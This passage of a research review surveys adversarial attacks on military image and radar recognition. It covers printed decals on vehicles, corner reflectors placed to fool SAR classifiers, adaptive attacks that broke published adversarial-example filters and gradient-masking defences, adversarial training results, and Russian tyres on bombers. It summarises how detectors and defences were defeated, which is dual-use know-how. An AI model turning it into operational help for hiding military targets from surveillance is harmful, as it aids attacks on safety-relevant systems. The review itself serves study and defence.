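For the physical test they printed the decal at reduced size, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from close by. A model at one-fiftieth scale, photographed from one-fiftieth of the distance, covers as many pixels as the real vehicle would. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without, and 21 of the pairs corresponded to heights inside the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

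Zero successes in 21 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as p = 0.133, the solution of (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05. The simulated rate for such views was 0.121, just below this limit. At that rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues therefore say only that they did not detect transfer, and they warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

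Even within the test, the bound is probably too low. The 21 pairs came from seven camera poses, and photographs from one pose, like neighbouring frames of a video, are unlikely to be independent. If all the pairs from a pose succeed or fail together, the test amounts to seven attempts, and the bound rises to about 0.35.

The three excluded pairs were taken from closer range. The detector found the vehicle in two of the three pictures without the decal, and missed it in one of those two once the decal was added. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, but it is consistent with the simulated effect of height.

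### Why the physical trials disagree

| Trial | Vehicle and view | Conditions the patch had to serve | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full-size Jeep, drone at up to about 120 m | Changing heights over forest and desert | Wrong boxes at about 30 m, no effect much above that |
| Du and colleagues | Three full-size cars, from 40 m and 60 m | One known place and height for each patch | Average scores down by 25–80% |
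| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models, equivalent to about 21–49 m | Many vehicles and heights | No success in 21 pairs |

Du and colleagues found an effect at 40 and 60 metres, while the RAND patches failed above 30, so height alone does not explain the table. The effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, which depends on the lens and the camera as well as the distance. A lens with twice the focal length gives the same view of the patch from twice as far away.

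Preparation probably matters as much. Du and colleagues designed each patch using hundreds of photographs taken at the same place and height, and with the same kind of view, as their later tests. The RAND drone climbed and descended over varied ground, and the 2026 decal had to work on vehicles absent from its design images. As in the 24-picture comparison, a patch that has to work in fewer situations can be much stronger in each. The attacker in Du and colleagues' trials had therefore prepared for a known camera in a known street, while the attackers in the other trials knew much less about where the camera would be.

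None of the three physical trials reports filming a plain printed sheet of the same size beside the optimised one, so the positive results look stronger than they are. The negative result is less firm than it looks because the samples were small. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about a hundred usable pairs would be enough to distinguish their simulated rate from zero, so a small laboratory could run a decisive experiment.

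A pattern made for a particular detector, place and height can lower the detector's scores for a real car, sometimes enough to hide it. No physical trial covered here shows a patch hiding a vehicle from a detector unfamiliar to its designer, or from a drone free to change height.

### Paint that people would also accept

Painting a whole vehicle gives the pattern more pixels than one flat panel does and keeps some of it in view from every side. Around 2019, researchers at FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, explored this for warships by adding computer-designed patterns to the hulls and superstructures of frigates in photographs. A classifier then took the frigates for civilian ships. The patterns worked less well when the researchers degraded them, and better again when they included such degradation in the design process. Because the researchers altered photographs, the result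 is digital, like RAND's near-zero detection rates.

Covering a whole vehicle brings back the problem of conflicting views, because colours that work from one angle may weaken the effect from another. Liang and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that directly addresses these conflicts. Much of the earlier work on full-vehicle camouflage used only simulators or toy cars.

A pattern that hides a tank from software may also make it obvious to people, and a commander would want to hide it from both. Several groups have therefore restricted the optimiser to certain patterns, such as natural textures or something that looks like rust. Others have tried to reduce both human attention and the network's attention to the vehicle.

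Such restrictions can weaken an attack, as the 2026 decal shows. Shrestha and colleagues began with an ordinary cargo marking and kept the optimised version close to its colours, with flat areas and a limited set of inks. At a fixed decal size, the unrestricted version made the segmentation model lose 4.2% of vehicles, and the fully restricted version 0.1%. The restrictions cut the number of values the program could adjust from 196,608 to 378. A larger decal with the same kind of restrictions reached 12.7%, so an attacker can regain some strength by using a larger decal if the vehicle has a big enough flat panel.

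The study measured the decal's resemblance to a cargo marking as a difference in colour. It had no human participants, so it did not test whether a person looking at the same picture would notice anything odd.

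## Reflectors and false signals against radar-image classifiers

Paint and printed patches have little effect on a radar, which does not record colour. An attacker has to change the echoes to change a radar image, as British crews did when they dropped the metallised strips codenamed Window over Hamburg.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) collects echoes while an aircraft or satellite flies past a scene, and software combines them into a picture as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Each pixel's brightness shows how strongly that patch of ground returned the radar's pulses. Vehicles look bright because metal surfaces that meet at right angles reflect the beam back to the radar. Smooth surfaces often deflect the beam and look dark, and tall objects leave dark shadows where it can't reach. SAR works at night and in any weather, but its pictures are hard to read. In the RAND study, Zhang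 and colleagues thought that a SAR analyst could tell apart the military vehicles in one set of pictures but that a layperson probably could not. This difficulty makes it attractive to automate the task.

A classifier trained on SAR images is the closest modern counterpart to a radar deceived by chaff, because it also relies on the strength of echoes. Attackers usually use a corner reflector, three metal plates joined at right angles, which returns a far stronger echo than its size would suggest. German engineers could distinguish bombers from drifting chaff by their motion, but this does not work for a parked tank and a reflector beside it, since neither moves. Distance also matters less for a reflector than for a printed patch, because the patch's pattern blurs as the camera climbs, while the reflector only has to be bright.

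### MSTAR and the ground around its vehicles

Most research on SAR classifiers uses one public image collection, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which Sandia National Laboratory recorded in the 1990s for a US military research programme. It covers ten vehicle types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each image is a small crop with the vehicle in the middle. In the standard test, neural networks trained on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees correctly identify about 99% of the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees.

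In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much recognition accuracy depends on the vehicle itself. He or she blanked out the central square of every picture, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a modern network on the frames. The network named the right vehicle type in 73.3% of the test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a study of simulated reflectors, reports that all the MSTAR pictures of a given target type show the same physical scene from different angles. Each type therefore came with its own patch of ground. The ground was all flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo, and a network can learn these differences. Shaya traces the first warnings about this to Schumacher and colleagues in 2004 and 2005, before neural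 networks became dominant in the field.

Shaya's result shows that the ground reveals the right answer, but it doesn't prove that a network trained on whole pictures uses the ground, since such a network also has the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured the ground's contribution directly in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They divided each picture into vehicle, shadow and ground and calculated each region's Shapley value, which in game theory is a contributor's share of a joint result. The calculation adds the regions to an empty picture one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the model's score for the right answer.

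Suppose there are only two regions, the vehicle and the ground. The vehicle alone gives a score of 6, the ground alone 4, and both together 9. The vehicle adds 6 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 5.5. The ground adds 4 or 3, so its value is 3.5, which is 39% of the total.

In the eight real networks, the ground contributed 27% to 50% of the score. The network at 50% took only 27% from the vehicle, yet it had the highest test accuracy of the eight, 98.2%. The standard test can't reveal this reliance on the ground, because its pictures pair each vehicle type with the same ground as the training pictures do. Li and colleagues found that the ground was a clue partly because the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground differed between vehicle types. When they randomised that ratio, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still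 used its texture.

A score above 99% on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence of how well a network would recognise the same tank on different ground. Shaya examined that question with ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. One test used new images from scenes the network had trained on. In the other, the network trained on sandstone and bare soil and was tested on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

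| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Everything outside the square | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In new scenes the network did better without the outer background, so what it had learned about the ground was causing errors. But removing that background recovered only 8 points of a very large loss. The square left in the image was 80 pixels wide and the vehicles typically fit a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining loss comes from that nearby ground and how much from changes in the vehicle's own echo.

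The radar's viewing angle matters too. MSTAR's standard test changes it by two degrees between training and testing. When Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR at some angles and tested them at others, accuracy averaged 57% for a difference of 15 degrees, 39% for 30 degrees and 26% for 45 degrees. Vehicle types with training images from only some angles were recognized even less accurately when the other types had images from every angle. At a difference of 45 degrees, their accuracy fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, because the network mostly classified them as types it had learned at that angle. An army is likely to lack images of an opponent's vehicles from some angles.

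### RAND's simulated reflectors

Zhang and colleagues gave their model a harder task than the standard test. They trained a detector to find each vehicle and name its type in scenes made by pasting MSTAR pictures onto wider radar backgrounds. They then calculated the echo of a corner reflector one foot wide and added it to the test pictures. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is the average precision from the patch trials averaged over the vehicle types.

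| Test pictures | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The starting figure is far below 99% because the detector has to find the vehicles before it can classify them. A few randomly placed reflectors made no difference. Zhang and colleagues also tried every position for three reflectors in a few scenes, and found that the reflectors did the most harm when they stood close together near a single vehicle.

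They still thought reflectors were a poor way to hide something. The detector's owner can retrain it, and the 56% in the last row suggests that this removes nearly all the benefit. Reflectors also make the area more conspicuous, because analysts know that bright spots in SAR images are likely to be man-made, and simple software can find them without a neural network. A reflector may therefore cause the other side to send a camera or ask a person to look.

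Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of the radar's resolution, or reflectors large enough to cover the vehicle completely, which they expected to work. Their reflector may also have been brighter than it should be in the MSTAR images. They calculated its echo for a Ku-band radar, but MSTAR's radar used the longer X-band wavelength, at which the same reflector returns a weaker echo.

The study did not include decoys, which limits what the retraining result shows. A detector that has learned to recognise a vehicle under a bright spot might begin to report a vehicle wherever there is a bright spot, and an opponent could then set out reflectors with nothing under them. The 56% figure comes from images with reflectors on the vehicles, so it does not show whether retraining also increased false acceptances.

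### Reflectors in calculated positions

RAND mostly put its reflectors in the obvious place, while other researchers have used a program to search for positions that a particular model handles badly. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, restricted the search to echoes that simple shapes such as corners and edges could produce. Adding one such echo to an MSTAR image fooled eight networks in an average of 53.7% of cases. Two echoes raised the average to 77.1%, and three raised it to 87.2%.

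A network trained on the simulated echoes gained an average of more than 40 percentage points of accuracy under attack across the tests. Training on ordinary pixel-level adversarial examples hardly helped against the echoes. Similarly, an American seeker adjusted to American flares was vulnerable to Soviet ones.

These attacks assume that the attacker knows which direction the radar will view the target from. This is a strong assumption, because a reflector works only over a limited range of angles. Lemeire and colleagues avoided it with a program that positioned and oriented four reflectors on and around a vehicle so that at least one would face the radar from any side. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the four reflectors fooled it on 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly, compared with 40.7% for three reflectors and 82.2% for eight.

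When the program placed four reflectors at random, still covering every side, the figure was 7.4%. This comparison, which the physical patch trials lacked, shows that brightness alone accounts for little of the effect. The model's weakness depends on exactly where the bright spots fall, and finding the right positions takes a search.

An attacker who knew the exact viewing angle could fool the model up to 99.2% of the time with one reflector, but each test reused the image the program had used to choose the reflector's position. When the angle was uncertain by up to 45 degrees, one reflector succeeded 47.3% of the time.

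All these figures depend on MSTAR, so the networks behind them may be relying partly on the grass in its images. MSTAR pictures also have no absolute scale of brightness, so Lemeire and colleagues had to choose how bright their reflectors would look. Their simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector, as well as the vehicle's shadow, which could hide a reflector behind it. The attacker would also need the radar's technical specifications. If the vehicle drove away, someone would have to set the reflectors out again.

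Knowing the target model mattered less consistently. Reflectors calculated for AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, fooled the general-purpose AlexNet in 76.9% of cases, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Reflectors calculated for the other networks were generally less effective when Lemeire and colleagues tested them on a different network.

### Nothing built so far

The SAR studies call these attacks physical because the changes obey the physics of radar. Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated one with a real radar and real objects. In an earlier Chinese-language review, *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) judged the work mostly theoretical, with no reliable way to produce the altered pictures in practice. A camera copies a printed pattern directly into its picture, but a radar builds its picture by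 adding up echoes, so any change must be present in the echoes in a form that survives the addition.

The newest studies haven't closed this gap. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, used a calculated pattern to dim ships in 100 test pictures. The detector's average precision fell from 97.9% (96.7% in the text) to 37.2%. The share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%, and its false detections rose from about one in every 23 pictures to one in every picture. They suggest that a jammer could produce the dimming by adding a signal to the ships' echoes, but they did not build one. Their pattern did much more damage than three earlier patch attacks, but the comparison favours it because the program used each ship's known position to place the new pattern and scattered the earlier patches at random.

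The same three researchers had also worked on *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which distorts the whole image slightly, and the background more than the vehicle, to exploit the networks' reliance on the ground. The attack had full access to each of eight networks trained on MSTAR and fooled them in 78.62% of cases on average. Zhang, Qin and colleagues concede that producing the distortion with real radar signals "remains challenging".

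They also say that attacks on SAR images often need more visible changes than attacks on photographs, because a SAR image contains little information and is mostly plain background. They give this as their reason for designing a new method, but they did not measure the difference, since all their experiments used SAR images. Lemeire and colleagues cite an earlier study that seems to conflict with this, in which digital attacks succeeded more often on SAR images than on photographs and transferred better between models. Both can be true, because a change that often fools a network may still be easy to notice against a plain background.

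How much it matters that a reflector shows up as a bright spot depends on who checks the images. Lemeire and colleagues argue that an attacker has less need to be subtle with SAR, because people find the images hard to interpret and probably leave the work to software. RAND objects to reflectors on the opposite assumption, that a bright spot will attract attention. That assumption fits an army that sends every unusual image to an analyst better than one that looks only at confirmed detections.

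### Deceiving the radar or only the model

Some countermeasures put false information into the radar picture, so they deceive human analysts as well as the classifier. Others exploit a weakness in the network and leave a picture that an analyst might still read correctly. The table sorts the methods by that difference. No study described here tested its altered pictures on analysts, so the entries in the third column are inferences.

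| Method | Effect on the model | Likely effect on an analyst | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False echoes from a transmitter | Deceived | Deceived | Argued by RAND, not tested |
| Reflectors large enough to cover the target | Misses the target | Can't identify it, but sees that something is there | Expected by RAND, not tested |
| One small reflector on a vehicle | Worse until retrained | Notices the bright spot | Simulated |
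| Small reflectors in calculated positions | Often deceived | Notices bright spots and may still recognise the vehicle | Simulated |
| Changes to pixels in the image file | Often deceived | Usually not deceived | Digital tests |

False echoes are the SAR version of the deceptive jamming that captures a tracking radar's range gate. A transmitter that stores and returns the radar's pulses can add noise or false objects anywhere in a scene. Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that an attacker with this equipment would have no reason to use a signal that fools only the software. They also judged that neural networks do not appear to add a weakness to SAR that an enemy would exploit in the field.

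Lemeire and colleagues' simulation is evidence against the second conclusion. The gap between 69.1% for calculated positions and 7.4% for random ones comes from the model, and RAND did only a small search for good positions. If the result holds outside a simulation, a model could fail where a trained analyst would not. But RAND's practical argument would still apply to an attacker choosing between the two approaches, because reflectors that work only until the model is retrained are worth less than a false echo that retraining can't remove.

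Retraining and human checking help mainly against methods that exploit the network. If a transmitter has placed a convincing false tank in the radar image, a better network and an experienced analyst are both working from the same false image, and only another source of information can correct them. Creating the false tank is hard because the transmitter must track the radar very accurately as it flies past. RAND left the question of how well the method works to a specialised study.

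## Filters for adversarial examples and the attacks that defeated them

Retraining protects a classifier mainly against alterations that its owner has already seen. Many researchers have instead tried leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a filter that detects and rejects altered images. The filter has the same role as the two-colour rule in a heat-seeking missile. That rule relies on flares being hotter than engines, and each filter relies on some property that supposedly distinguishes adversarial examples from natural images.

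Like a missile seeker, a filter can make two kinds of error. It can accept an altered image or reject a natural one, so a high detection rate is of little use if the filter also rejects many natural images.

Researchers developed most of these filters on small public image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object such as aeroplanes and trucks.

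### Ten claimed differences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten filters that other researchers had proposed over the previous year. Three used a second neural network trained to recognise adversarial examples. Three broke the image, or the values inside the network, into components and looked for unusual patterns among them. Two compared the statistics of natural and altered images. One blurred each image before classifying it, and one switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

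Six of the ten filters did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know that a filter existed. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

Designers missed these filters' weaknesses partly because they tested them against weak attacks. A filter that examined the network's inner layers caught 99% of the adversarial examples made by two simple methods. Against a stronger method, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of natural images. If ten images in a thousand were altered, it would catch about eight of them and reject about 277 natural ones.

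Another reason was that MNIST digits are centered, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. Typical attacks changed those pixels slightly, and one filter worked by detecting this. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank border, it found no difference between altered and original images. The filter had learned a quirk of the dataset, much as the radar classifiers had learned the grass around the MSTAR vehicles. Another filter judged how typical an image was by comparing the network's internal activations for it with those for training images of the same label. On CIFAR-10, it rated the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

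Most designers had also not properly tested their filters against attackers who knew about them. One group trained the classifier to put adversarial examples in a separate class, which caught 98.5% of an unaware attacker's images of digits. An informed attacker succeeded every time, changing the images only 10% more on average. The filter was a neural network and had adversarial examples too, so the attacker could search for images that got past it and were also misclassified.

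Keeping the filter's details secret made little difference. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training images and the defender the other half, and the attacker built a copy of the filtered network. Images made to deceive the copy deceived the original 98% of the time. These images had to be changed more than twice as much as a fully informed attacker's, but nearly all of that extra change was also needed against a network with no filter. The experiment favored the attacker, because an army copying an opponent's classifier would rarely have images so similar to the opponent's.

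The filter that switched off random parts of the network did best, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. It looked fairly effective against their first informed attack, catching 60% of the images. They worked out why that attack failed and designed a better one, which succeeded 98% of the time. The CIFAR-10 images needed about five times as much change as before, but people still couldn't see it.

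Combining filters didn't solve the problem either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Carlini and four others reported that an attacker who knew the defense could beat a combination of detectors with small changes, and that the combination was not much harder to beat than the individual detectors. This differs from the experience with flares, where one burning object has to get past every rule at once. An attacker can separately change thousands of values in an image file, which probably leaves enough freedom to get past several filters together.

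### Defences that hid the gradient

Some defences process each image, or change the network, so that the classifier gives the right answer despite the attack, instead of rejecting the image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences, including one detection method, from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had all claimed protection against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven of the nine defences relied on an effect that Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

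A defence can spoil the gradient that an attacker follows while leaving the adversarial examples in place. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually does not affect the output, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attacker's search has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push several pixels to the next level and produce a wrong answer. The network remains about as vulnerable as before to an attacker who finds the direction in some other way.

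Other designs had the same effect. Some used randomness, which makes each calculated gradient differ from the last. Others used very long chains of calculation, which make the gradient shrink or grow until it is useless.

The designers tested their defences with standard attacks and took the attacks' failure as a sign of strength. In one case, their own results showed that their white-box attack was too weak. The defence re-encoded pixel values in coarse steps and added training on adversarial examples. It kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 67% against images made to deceive a different model. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence can also use those images, so a good white-box attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 30%.

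Some designers had thought of stronger attacks but dismissed them as requiring too much computation. One group, whose defense randomly resized each image, reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and said that an attack covering a larger range of random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero.

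### Informed attackers who still weren't good enough

By 2020 nearly all designers tested their defences against an adaptive adversary. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and found better attacks on all of them. When contacted, the designers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

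The table shows some of the losses from the 2018 and 2020 studies. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, with an attacker who may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit, written as 8/255, is about 3% of the scale, and people can hardly see the change.

| Defence | Year of the study | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
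| Coarse re-encoding of pixel values, plus training on adversarial examples | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Shifting each image towards a more typical one | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Several networks whose answers form an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, plus training on adversarial examples | 2020 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Deleting random pixels and rebuilding the image, plus training on adversarial examples | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
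| A filter for each class, trained on adversarial examples | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Designers commonly tested their defences with an attack that had beaten somebody else's, without adapting it. Others stopped the attack's search after too few steps, or gave it several goals at once, so that progress towards one undid progress towards another. Complicated defences made these mistakes more likely.

One filter in the 2020 study relied on the claim that random noise changes a network's answer more for adversarial examples than for natural images. This is true of the images that standard attacks produce. Some of those attacks stop as soon as the answer changes, which leaves the image so close to the boundary that noise can easily change the answer back. Others continue until the network is far more confident than it is about natural images. The filter's designers reported that it caught 71.4% of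 attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images that were as stable under noise as natural ones and drew as much confidence from the network. The filter caught none of them, but still rejected some natural images.

The filter worked only against adversarial examples made with a few familiar attacks, much as the AIM-9P's rule worked against American flares. An attacker can use other methods, and one with a copy of the filter can search for adversarial examples that it accepts.

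Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the last defence in the table to hold. Its designers had kept it simple and had written an attack specially for it. But that attack tried to deceive the filters of all the wrong classes at once, so it used up most of the permitted change on filters that didn't matter. It needed to deceive only the filter of the class that the network had chosen.

Tramèr and colleagues warned designers against copying their attacks as a standard test, because someone can build a weak defence that stops any given known attack. Automated testing has the same limit. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run without adjustment, had already been tried on four of the thirteen defences. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely, and it was not suited to many of the filters at all.

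### What a strong filter would imply

Designing a new attack for every filter is slow. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) offers a way to judge a filter's claimed robustness before anyone attacks it. He proved that if a filter is robust to changes of a given size, then a classifier robust to changes of half that size must exist.

Let ε be the size of the largest change that the filter can handle. For a given natural image, this means that the system accepts the original and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε of the original.

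Now suppose an attacker changes the image by no more than ε/2, and the defender has to name the object without the option of rejecting the image. If the filter accepts the altered image, the defender uses its label, which is correct. If the filter rejects it, the defender searches all the images within ε/2 of the altered one, picks any that the filter accepts, and uses that label. The search can't come up empty, because the original image lies within ε/2. Whatever it finds is at most

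ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

from the original, and within that distance the filter never accepts an image with a wrong label. The answer is therefore correct.

Nobody could run this search in practice, because there are far too many images to check. Tramèr's argument that strong claims are suspect also depends on his judgement that robust classifiers are held back by a shortage of training data, not of computing power. His construction uses no extra data, so he would be surprised if a simple filter produced a far better classifier this way. He gives evidence for the judgement but says he doesn't know whether it is true.

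One filter's designers claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. By the proof, that would give a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that size. He examined fourteen published filters this way, and the claims for twelve of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time.

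A filter can pass this check and still fail. The noise filter was one of the two that passed, but Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it completely. Its claimed accuracy of 66% against changes of 8/255 implied only 66% at 4/255. Classifiers had already reached 79% at 4/255, so the claim looked modest even though it was false.

The proof also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 into an equally impractical filter robust to ε. Rejecting doubtful images may therefore roughly double the size of attack that a defender can handle. Results from defences with a mathematical guarantee, which no attack can overturn, fit this estimate. One guaranteed classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and an efficient guaranteed filter reached 37% at 8/255.

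### Training on adversarial examples

Two of the nine defences from 2018 held up as well as their designers had claimed, and both used adversarial training. At each step, the training program looks for the change to an image that raises the loss most, within a set limit. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its correct label. In symbols, training looks for the weights w that give

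min over w of the average over images of [ max over δ within ε of loss(x + δ, y, w) ]

where x is an image, y its label and δ the change. As in Weiner and Rocklin's formula for missile defence, the defender chooses first and the opponent then does the most damage possible. The method needs no claim that altered images look different. It tries to make the network give the right answer for them, which moves the boundary away from the training images.

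The main version of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where an ordinary network falls to about zero. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. Four of the six defences in the table above added something to adversarial training, and all four did worse than adversarial training alone. An added component that makes adversarial examples hard to find also makes them hard to find during training, so the network is trained on weak ones.

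Adversarial training can lower accuracy when there is no attack. Suppose a network can use either a clue that is right 90% of the time and that small changes can't affect, or a faint pattern that is right 99% of the time but that an attacker can reverse. Ordinary training favours the faint pattern, which gives 99% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. Adversarial training favours the first clue, which gives 90% in both cases. Researchers have proved that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable for certain tasks, and the accuracy figures below suggest that it is common.

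The protection also weakens as the changes grow. Tramèr attacked a leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of several sizes.

| Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85% |
| 4/255 | 79% |
| 10/255 | 59% |
| 13/255 | 44% |

He used a single kind of attack here, so the real figures may be somewhat lower.

How well a defense works depends on the kind of change an attacker makes as well as its size. Athalye and colleagues note that training on slight changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against changes constrained in other ways, such as large changes to a few pixels. Training on pixel-level changes similarly did little against Peng and colleagues' simulated reflectors. According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a network trained on examples from one attack can also overfit, learning to resist that attack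 in particular. Researchers therefore commonly measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, despite the gaps found in 2020.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 ranked models with ordinary models to measure how much performance the defences sacrificed. The table gives the leading model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is much larger, with 1,000 classes. The last column is an average over the defended models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary model of exactly the same design.

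| Collection | Largest change allowed | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The top three all come from one 2024 paper, and Bunzel notes that RobustBench lists nothing newer. The figures give the ranking as of July 2026, and researchers may have reported better results elsewhere since 2024.

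Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% to 75% since the 2018 study. But an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 3% can still defeat the leading model on a quarter of the pictures, even though the model has only ten classes to tell apart.

Bunzel also gives a larger average loss for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, using approximate matches where no exact one exists. That figure is probably too high because, for the leading CIFAR-100 model, it is based on an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, the number Bunzel lists for the stand-in network on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks of the designs used for comparison typically score about 81% on CIFAR-100.

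Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.5%, and under a full-knowledge attack it would presumably score about zero. If a share q of all images is under attack, the two models are equally accurate overall when

99.5(1 − q) = 93.6(1 − q) + 75.28q

which gives a q of about 7%. Below that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. For ImageNet, where the best ordinary model scores 91%, the share is about 16%. An opponent would choose the images that matter most, so a defender might accept the loss for much rarer attacks. Jackman's two-colour rule, which was always active, involved a similar choice.

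### Image files and printed patches

These studies mostly used everyday photographs and handwritten digits, and the attackers changed pixel values directly in the image files, usually with full access to the model. A printed patch already has to work when photographed and from several angles, and having to get past a filter as well would tend to weaken it. A filter that fails against altered files might therefore do better against printed patches.

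High robust accuracy is weak evidence that a network will resist a patch. A patch covers a small part of the picture but can change the pixels there completely, far beyond the 8/255 limit. A network could resist slight changes across the whole picture and still fail when someone puts a bright poster on a car roof.

Tramèr's proof does not cover patch filters, because it requires a measure of distance in which two changes made together are never larger than the sum of their sizes. A patch is usually measured by how many neighbouring pixels it covers. If someone adds a patch in one corner of a picture and another in the opposite corner, the result differs from the original in two separate places, and no single patch of the same combined area could have produced it. The half-size rule therefore cannot be used to show that a claim about a patch filter is implausible, and testers still have to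 attack the filter itself.

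## Tyres, boxes and dummy targets against machine vision in the field

Researchers who attack an image-recognition model can count their successes because they have the model, the images and the correct labels. Armies at war rarely publish such counts. Since 2023 Russian forces have laid tyres on bombers, painted aircraft shapes on concrete and covered trucks in zebra stripes, and outsiders have had to judge the results from photographs and expert opinion.

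### Tyres on bombers

Satellite pictures from August 2023 showed tyres on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 aircraft with tyres around the top of the fuselage, and on some Tu-95s the tyres continued along the wings. The practice continued and spread to Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, where DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers.

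Some observers took the tyres for a crude shield against Ukrainian drones, which had attacked Engels-2 many times. The War Zone, a defence news site, thought it more likely that Russia wanted to confuse image-matching seekers, which compare camera images with pictures loaded before launch. Radio jamming does not affect these seekers, so the aircraft's appearance is one of the few things the defender can change.

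The site based its explanation partly on timing. The tyres appeared just after news that Ukraine had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, reportedly with an infrared imaging seeker. Ukraine had also begun to receive Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which use imaging infrared seekers. But the drone raids also came before the tyres, so the timing fits both explanations.

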